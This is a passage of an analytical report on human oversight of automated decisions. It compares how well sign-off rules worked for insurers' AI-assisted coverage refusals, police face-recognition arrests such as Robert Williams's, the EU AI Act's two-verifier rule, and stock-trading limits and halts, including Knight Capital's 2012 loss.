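The law is less clear about approvals. Read literally, the sentence about determinations of medical necessity covers approvals as well as denials. But another provision allows ordinary staff to approve requests, and the explicit ban on software covers only denying, delaying and modifying them. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft under which a physician would have supervised AI-based approvals too. The final text is easier to read as allowing software to approve requests.

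Under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a Medicare Advantage plan's refusal on medical grounds "must be reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional" before the plan issues it. The reviewer must have a current, unrestricted licence and relevant expertise. Plans must also consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

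In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that software can assist with a decision but the plan is responsible for making sure that the software follows CMS rules (Heart Rhythm Society, 2024). An algorithm would break those rules if it relied on a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history", according to the memo as quoted by AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals.

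Several states passed similar laws in 2025, and small differences in wording could matter a lot. Maryland adopted a ban much like California's. Nebraska prohibits AI only from being the sole basis for a refusal, so an insurer might comply by adding a quick signature. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a refusal, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

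The usual reason for treating approvals and refusals differently is that a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, whereas a mistaken refusal can harm the patient's health. Automatic approval also saves time. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites a pilot by a Massachusetts insurer in which a tool processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. However, a mistaken approval can also harm the patient by allowing unnecessary surgery, which a human check on refusals does not prevent.

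If software approves the easy requests, the clinician sees only those the software would not approve, so receiving a request hints that it should be denied. Automation bias could lead the clinician to follow that hint, even if the screen shows no recommendation.

### 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing refusals of claims in batches. A system called PxDx compared the tests and procedures on each bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and marked the claim for refusal if they did not match. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to refuse 50.

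Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so no patient was denied care. That timing makes these refusals less serious than a refusal of surgery, although a patient could still have to pay the bill.

PxDx was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no refusal went out without a doctor's signature. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the real decision point came earlier, when the software compared the two codes. That comparison was close to a technical trigger, and the doctors signed its output. An insurer could hardly reconcile this with California's requirement to consider the patient's history, but it might try to argue that the process complies with a law that only stops AI from being the sole basis for a refusal.

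### Did the software decide?

A lawsuit over another tool, nH Predict, also concerns the difference between signing a refusal and deciding on it. In 2023, the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth over its refusal to cover post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that follows a hospital stay. They allege that the tool, developed by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, overrode doctors' judgement, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the legal claim as a breach of the plaintiffs' insurance agreements.

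UnitedHealth denies this. In Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The spokesperson describes it as a guide to the help a patient may need in a facility and at home, and says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a clinician might sign every refusal and apply Medicare's criteria on paper, yet almost never depart from what the software predicted. To find out whether this happened, a court would need to know how often reviewers disagreed with the tool and what happened to those who did. The March 2026 order may bring some of this information to light, because it granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories of documents.

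The case is far from decided. In February 2025 the judge let only some of the claims proceed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for expert evidence on whether the families can sue on behalf of a class of members to September 2026. In August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, based on the rule that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families objected that the company had known for months that they were seeking to recover part of their premiums.

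### What appeals can reveal

Critics of insurers often point to how many refusals are overturned on appeal. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and that the plans fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that insurers refused 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers, so the difference between the two years is not a trend.

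The 80.7% covers only refusals that people appealed, so it does not show that four in five of all refusals are wrong. Out of every 1,000 refusals in 2024, people appealed about 115. The plans overturned about 93 of these and upheld 22, and nobody contested the other 885. The plans got about 91% of all refusals right if every uncontested one was correct, and about 2% if every uncontested one was mistaken. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeal figures alone cannot narrow the range. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make 80.7% too high as an estimate for all refusals, but some patients with strong cases are too ill or too discouraged to appeal.

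An overturned refusal is not necessarily the reviewer's mistake either. The doctor may have left a scan out of the original request and attached it to the appeal, in which case the reviewer was right on the evidence available. The figures also don't show whether a reviewer spent a second or an hour on a refusal before signing it.

*Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) describes a federal inspector general's report on 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, which refused between 0.4% and 23% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. The same federal rules require all of them to have a clinician review their refusals. Some may have sicker members or receive better-documented requests, but differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. An insurer's policies probably influence the outcome more than the signature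 requirement does.

### A contractor paid from the savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly, rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including the steroid injection in the example. Private contractors review the requests, and CMS expects them to use AI or similar technology.

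The woman's doctor can ask the contractor for approval first, or give the injection and let the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor's software may approve a request without human review, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

Other companies, which process Medicare's bills, formally pay or deny the claim. But a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that these companies are "bound by" the contractor's determination (*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026). The contractor therefore makes the decision. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has given the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. If a patient gives up on the injection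 after the first refusal, her case will not appear in any appeal statistics.

CMS pays the contractor a percentage of the savings from requests that never lead to a paid claim. Suppose the average bill for the injection is $1,000 and the contractor's share is 20%. If Medicare would have denied 3% of such claims anyway, CMS reduces the savings by 3%, so the refusal earns the contractor 0.20 × $1,000 × 0.97, or $194, while an approval earns nothing. The contractor loses the $194 if the doctor successfully resubmits the request or wins an appeal. The 20% is invented because, as Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports, CMS and one of the contractors declined to disclose the terms.

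The American Medical Association warned CMS that paying companies according to how much care they refuse could lead them to refuse necessary care. CMS relies on audits and quality scores to prevent this, and can withhold payments or end a contract. But a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. In the example, the contractor would still receive at least $175 for the refusal. A contractor therefore still profits from a mistaken refusal that nobody contests, unless an audit finds a wider pattern.

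The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. The New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although its agreement allowed three days. Records that EFF obtained include a report of one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. Unfinished software could therefore lead to automatic approval or weeks of waiting, depending on which default the contractor chose.

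CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix, the contractor for Washington. EFF found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. That rate is high even for traditional Medicare, which refused 22.9% of the few requests it received in 2024, but WISeR targets services that CMS already suspected were wasteful. Genzeon and the Arizona contractor, Zyter, largely blamed a rushed start for their problems.

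Patients received less of the targeted care. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) compares the pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Steroid injections were 15% below the expected level, and the other targeted services together were nearly 20% below it. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop includes refusals, delays and treatments that doctors no longer thought worth requesting. It shrank after the first three months, which could mean that a backlog was clearing or that doctors were learning what the contractors want.

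CMS notes that an earlier Medicare programme of prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips did not lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This gives some reason for optimism, but that programme did not pay its reviewers a share of the savings.

GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a proposal to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress left the ban out of a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December.

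### Does the signature protect the patient or the software?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. He compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often accept bad advice and reject good advice, so they cannot reliably provide the protection that the policies are meant to ensure. Yet the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed tool, because officials can point to the human check instead of showing that the tool works. When something goes wrong, the reviewer can then be blamed instead of those who built or bought the tool.

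Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would also have a chance to review and reject the plan.

WISeR fits much of this argument. CMS has presented clinician review as a safeguard but has declined to explain the logic of one contractor's algorithm. EFF is still seeking records of any tests for accuracy or bias. So far, though, there is little sign that individual clinicians are being blamed. CMS sent its warnings to the contractors, and the nH Predict lawsuit names companies as defendants.

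Requiring a named clinician to sign a denial is useful mainly for what can happen afterwards, and less for improving the decision itself. The treating doctor can call the reviewer and argue. A licensed reviewer can also be disciplined, unlike software. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court allowed the state medical board to pursue an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve gallbladder surgery, though not all states have taken this view. Signatures also leave records. ProPublica could calculate how quickly Cigna's doctors refused claims because the company had counted their refusals.

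Green's criticism is the stronger one if the signature is the only safeguard, since threatening doctors with discipline doesn't give them time to read. It would also be unfair to punish a doctor for following a pace that the employer set, and doing so would make the doctor a moral crumple zone. But the law can hold the company responsible even when the reviewer is named. Under the State of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, although it can still dispute causation or argue that someone else shares the fault.

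### Time, information, freedom and pay

Reviewing every refusal would take clinicians less time than the volume of requests suggests. Spending ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 would have taken about 683,000 hours, or roughly 340 full-time reviewers across the industry. That number would double if they also read an equal number of files that they then approved. At Cigna's pace of 1.2 seconds per refusal, one doctor could have signed all 4.1 million in about eight months.

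The reviewer also needs the patient's record and the treating doctor's reasons, as California requires, not just a code and a recommendation. Hiding the software's recommendation until the clinician has reached a provisional decision might help, although the clinician would still know that the software had not approved the request.

A reviewer's freedom to disagree depends on the employer. A reviewer who is formally allowed to approve a request may not do so if managers treat each approval as deviating from a target. European regulators consider a related issue when they assess whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful.

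Pay is easier to regulate. A District of Columbia law prohibits financial incentives for reviewing physicians based on how many requests they refuse, and requires reviewers to have the same specialty as a doctor who would usually treat the condition, or a similar one. The ban covers the physician's own pay but would not by itself remove the kind of incentive that WISeR gives the company. Paying contractors a flat fee for each review, whatever the result, would remove that incentive, but it would also reward speed.

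Regulators could test whether these conditions produce real decisions, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. They could add fictional requests that clearly meet the coverage criteria to those the software has marked for refusal, then count how many the clinicians approve. A doctor who signs each refusal in 1.2 seconds would approve almost none of the fictional requests.

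## Arrests after a face match: corroboration and two-person rules

Several people usually have to agree before US police arrest someone they found through a face search, whereas one clinician can sign an insurance refusal. An examiner picks out a face, a detective requests a warrant, a supervisor and a prosecutor approve the request, and a magistrate issues the warrant. The arrest is the binding action, and the suspect normally stays free if any of these people refuses or does nothing.

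CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, even though so many approvals should make such mistakes rare.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) explains that the software finds the face and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. The software then compares this template with those of the photographs in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, and each product has its own scale.

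The software then lists the highest-scoring photographs as candidates. The police can set a minimum score for candidates, or have the software return a fixed number however low they score. An examiner compares the candidates with the probe image and may report one as an investigative lead, meaning a person worth investigating. An arrest requires probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. A 2017 US Justice Department policy template states that a face search does not establish probable cause without further investigation.

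Even a very accurate search can produce wrong candidates if the database is large. Suppose the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in a million comparisons. Michigan's database held about 49 million photographs in 2019, so a search would produce about 49 wrong candidates. If the culprit is also on the list, one candidate in 50 is right, and if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. With an error rate of one in ten million, the search would still produce about five wrong candidates on average. The same software would work well for unlocking a phone, because it would compare each face only with the owner's.

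Error rates in practice depend on the photograph and the person. King cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which the best algorithms reached 99.99% accuracy on 12 million police photographs under ideal conditions. But NIST reported in 2019 that false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than 100. King's own research found higher rates for African Americans. A blurred probe image makes errors more likely because it lowers the right person's match score towards the scores of strangers who look similar. Algorithms have improved since 2019, but Michigan's database had grown to about 55 million photographs by 2023.

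### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

King wrote his report for the lawyers of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit. In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in the city. Five months later a detective asked for a face search, and the Detroit police forwarded three stills from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police. An examiner there, Jennifer Coulson, cropped one still and searched the state database with two algorithms, which each returned 243 candidates. King estimates that the face measured 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him 35 could be enough if the image was otherwise nearly ideal.

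Williams's photograph from an expired driving licence ranked ninth on one list. He wasn't on the other list, and neither list included his current licence photograph, although it was in the database. The FBI's system returned no candidates. Coulson compared faces feature by feature and chose Williams herself, although the algorithm had ranked eight other photographs above his. Her notes rated the still as "poor" and listed eight of 13 features as wholly or partly hidden. She later testified that she did nothing about his absence from the second list and did not look at the scores, according to a transcript published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024), which helped represent Williams.

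Coulson sent her lead to a senior colleague, who agreed four minutes later. The colleague had received the two photographs but not the 486 candidates or the notes. The Detroit police's intelligence unit forwarded the lead without comparing the faces itself. The report stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not provide probable cause.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives Williams's account of what followed. Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. Bussa instead showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She already knew that face recognition had produced a match, and she held a still from the video while she looked at the photographs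 and picked Williams.

Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day, stating that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams. Bussa did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. A sergeant with no investigative experience signed the request because nobody in Bussa's chain of command was in the office. In August a prosecutor approved it and a magistrate issued the warrant, both without having received the video.

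Officers arrested Williams in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day, investigators showed him the still and he held it up beside his face. They realised he was the wrong man but said they had no authority to release him, so he spent about eight more hours in custody, for a total of roughly 30. Inaction would have left him free before the warrant, but once he was in custody it kept him there until somebody with the right authority acted. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks later.

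### Why the approvals did not stop the error

Six people besides Bussa had accepted the identification or approved the request: the examiner, her colleague, the contractor, the sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate. Ten months passed between the match and the arrest, so unlike the Cigna doctors, they had enough time. But people later in the process knew less about the match. The magistrate could not have seen that the still was blurred or that Williams was missing from the second list, because the request mentioned neither.

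The contractor had compared the same video with the same man's face, so her choice was not a second piece of evidence. Line-ups have a more general weakness after a face search. In a fair line-up of six photographs, a witness who guesses will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But a face search selects people for their resemblance to the culprit, so an innocent suspect found this way may look more like the culprit than the other five do, and even a careful witness may choose him. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

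A second examiner also adds less protection when they defer to the first. Suppose each of two examiners, working alone, would accept 20% of wrong candidates. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second always defers to the first, both accept 20%. If the second defers in half the cases and checks independently in the rest, both accept 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%.

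The Michigan State Police already required a second opinion in March 2019. In another transcript from the ACLU (2024), Krystal Howard said that reviewers received only the chosen lead. They could open the original search but did not have to, and she guessed that they opened it about half the time. A reviewer who sees only one candidate can judge whether that person resembles the face in the search photo, but not whether other candidates look just as similar.

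Reviewers can also make the same mistake without influencing each other, as the people and the classifier often did when judging the same agent commands. Suppose 15 of every 100 wrong candidates look so much like the person in a blurred still that nobody could tell them apart, and each examiner carelessly accepts five of the other 85, so each again accepts 20%. If two examiners who never speak to each other must both accept a match, they would still accept just over 15% of the wrong candidates, and adding ten more examiners would not bring the figure below 15%.

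A second examiner therefore helps most against carelessness, especially if that examiner sees several candidates without knowing which one the first chose. When an innocent person closely resembles the suspect, police need evidence other than the face. Checking Williams's phone records or asking where he had been could have helped even if he had looked exactly like the thief. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. The police also had a number plate they associated with the suspected thief, and it had no connection to Williams.

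Additional approvals have a cost too. If each examiner wrongly rejects 10% of correct candidates, requiring both to agree loses 19% of them.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), also allows police to run face searches only on still images and only to investigate certain violent crimes and home invasions, so they could not run one for stolen watches.

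The most important rule is that police must establish probable cause by means other than face recognition. A match combined with a line-up identification is not enough, and police need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA or phone data. This rule would probably have prevented the arrest in the Williams case, because Bussa had only a match and a line-up.

The line-up rules address the contractor's role by letting only someone who saw the suspect in person take part as a witness. A supervisor must first confirm reliable evidence against the suspect apart from the match. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness about the face search.

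Two examiners and a supervisor must sign each lead, and two commanding officers must approve in writing before an arrest or warrant request. The lead report must go with any warrant request and must describe the probe image's defects and give the number and dates of other photographs of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, a commander or magistrate would have learned that the match came from an old photograph and that a newer one existed.

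Detroit's experience suggests that the corroboration rule matters more than the sign-offs. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department says it introduced three independent sign-offs after the Williams arrest. But in 2023 a woman who was eight months pregnant said the department had wrongly charged her with carjacking after a face match. The police chief announced further restrictions that August.

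The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the police may not propose weaker rules before then. Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Officers had to apply the new rules to open investigations before making any arrest. This was needed because, according to the complaint, officers arrested Williams on an earlier match even after a September 2019 policy had barred face searches for non-violent thefts.

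### Police forces that relied on the match alone

In January 2025 the *Washington Post* published an investigation into how other police forces used face matches. According to the text in the AI Incident Database, 23 forces supplied enough detail to show whether officers had looked for corroboration. Nearly two thirds of them had arrested people without independent evidence. Another 17 had made arrests but supplied too little detail to tell, so the share among all 40 could be anywhere from about 38% to 80%.

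An arrest without corroboration may still be of the right person, but the *Post* also examined eight wrongful arrests. Police had failed to check alibis in six of them and to collect key evidence in five, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). Seven of the eight people arrested were Black. Some officers had called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

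One of the police forces in the investigation, in Florence, Kentucky, had made arrests in four cases without independent corroboration. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit against a Florence detective to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio still has to prove his allegations.

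Other recent cases involve longer detention or several police forces. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million lawsuit* (2026). ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026) describes a Florida man's suit against several agencies.

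A corroboration rule is hard to enforce if nobody outside the police knows about the match. After a woman was wrongly jailed in Maryland, a lawyer at the Innocence Project told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who leave face recognition out of a warrant request are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". A magistrate who reads only that a witness identified the suspect has no reason to ask how the suspect came to be in the line-up.

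### Two verifiers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes the second check a legal requirement, with a large exception for the police. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software that identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

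Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police, even though their mistakes can put people in jail.

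Michigan's procedure in 2019 might have passed this test, since two trained people approved the match, but that depends on what "separately" means. If each person only has to record a decision, a four-minute reply to a colleague's email might be enough. The Act's preamble supports this lenient reading, because it says that the operator may be one of the two people and that automatic logs of their separate verifications could suffice. A stricter reading would require the second person to reach a conclusion without relying on the first.

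Article 14(5) concerns only whether the identification is right, not whether other evidence links the person to the crime. Article 26 comes closer to Detroit's corroboration rule because, when police search recorded images, it forbids them from relying solely on the system's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Article 14 now applies to this class of high-risk system from 2 December 2027.

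### The city, the detective and the vendor

Williams sued the city, its police chief and Bussa. The city settled the claims against all three, paying without admitting liability. According to ClickOnDetroit's *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (2020), James Craig, the police chief at the time of the arrest, had already apologised for what he called "shoddy investigative work" and said he was considering disciplinary action. The prosecutor's office also apologised, and said in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* that the police investigation had not justified the charges.

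Bussa fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone less well than the hurried loan officer does. Bussa had months to investigate and could have asked Williams for an alibi. But blaming him alone would ignore the role of the department, which had no policy on face recognition when it requested the search. According to the complaint, he had also received no training as a detective. Making the city pay therefore seems fairer than leaving him with the whole debt.

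Williams did not sue DataWorks Plus, which supplied the search software, or the Michigan State Police. King concludes that the software worked as configured, finding similar faces for people to judge. A vendor would bear more of the blame if it had sold a list of similar faces as proof of identity or concealed how often its product was wrong. In this case, the report the detective received included a warning not to treat the match as an identification.

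Courts may now hold individual detectives to such warnings. In Kentucky, the judge refused at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. If so, the detective will struggle to argue that he did not know a match needed checking.

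## Trading limits and automatic halts

A stock exchange can turn an order into a binding trade in less than a thousandth of a second, whereas the approvals before Robert Williams's arrest took months. Once the exchange matches an order to buy with an order to sell, the buyer must pay and the seller must deliver, even if programs placed both orders. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. A person approving one trade every five seconds without a break would have needed nearly eight months to approve them all.

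Brokers and exchanges therefore depend heavily on technical triggers, and an order within the preset limits goes ahead without anyone looking at it.

### Limits at the broker and at the exchange

A broker's computers can check an order before it leaves the firm. A size check rejects any order above a preset number of shares or amount of money. A credit check adds the order to what the customer has already committed and rejects it if the total exceeds the customer's limit. If a customer with a limit of $10 million has committed $9.8 million, the computer rejects an order for another $300,000, even if the trade is sensible.

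Exchanges also limit prices. In the US, a price band confines trades in each share to a range around its average price over the previous five minutes. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry trade association, gives the width of the band as 5% (for the shares of large companies), 10% or 20%, or the lesser of 15 cents and 75% for the cheapest shares.

Suppose such a share has averaged $100, so nobody may sell it below $95. If the lowest offer drops to $95, NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* requires the exchange that lists the company to pause trading in the share unless all the shares offered at that price are bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds.

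A large fall in the whole market triggers a wider halt. If the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, drops 7% below its previous close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A drop of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a drop of 20% ends trading for the day. The two 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

The NYSE plan provides price bands only for regular trading hours, which end at 4 p.m. This became a problem when exchanges prepared to trade through the night. In May, Clancy (2026) reported in *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading* that questions about circuit breakers remained open. NYSE Arca scheduled its 23-hour trading to start on 6 December, with temporary volatility protections and revised halt rules, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading*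 (2026).

As a last resort, a firm can use a kill switch, which cancels its open orders and blocks new ones. The switch cannot undo completed trades, and staff may hesitate to use it because stopping partway can leave the firm holding shares it meant to sell within seconds.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had several automatic limits, but none could stop the program that failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed the events in its settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). According to the SEC, the trouble began in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

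The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The code was supposed to replace it, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check.

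From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled their orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had finished. It turned 212 small customer orders into trades of 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 companies, and had sold shares it did not own, worth about $3.15 billion, in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

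Senior employees saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The trades also went into an account that held positions from several sources, so employees could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the router remained connected to the market, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

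The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than a second. Enforcing a limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but at the same growth rate an automatic cut-off at $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

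Knight already had such a cut-off for some strategies in another trading group. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

An organisational rule might have prevented the loss more easily than any cut-off. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have revealed the missed server. This check would have been more useful than the second check in Michigan's face searches, because a technician can simply look up whether a server has the new code.

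### The five-second pause of May 2010

An automatic pause had worked well two years earlier, during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. Part of the fall took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500.

Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. According to testimony from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, the futures exchange's software pauses trading as a safeguard when it detects that waiting stop orders could move the price by more than a set amount. The pause lasts five seconds for E-Mini futures.

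During the pause on 6 May, traders and their programs could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with bringing in the buyers who started the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and no one can test what would have happened without it. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short after major news.

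Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate a falling market, but it was enough here because the market was short of buyers and the pause gave them a chance to return. The same pause would not have helped Knight, because its faulty server would have kept sending orders when trading resumed. Knight needed a halt that lasted until a person had found the fault.

The futures pause did not protect buyers and sellers of individual shares. Some firms had entered placeholder prices, from a penny to $100,000, that they never expected anyone to accept. Some trades took place at these prices during the crash. The SEC later required such firms to keep their quotes within a reasonable range, and the exchanges introduced price bands.

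### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit cost roughly $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 companies' shares.

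The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice the error. The trader checked a field that should have displayed the order's total value, but its price feed was unavailable. The software substituted a price of −1, multiplied it by the number of units and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible unless the trader scrolled down. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or dismiss every soft warning with one click, and dismissed them without scrolling. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

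The FCA's figures show what became of the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
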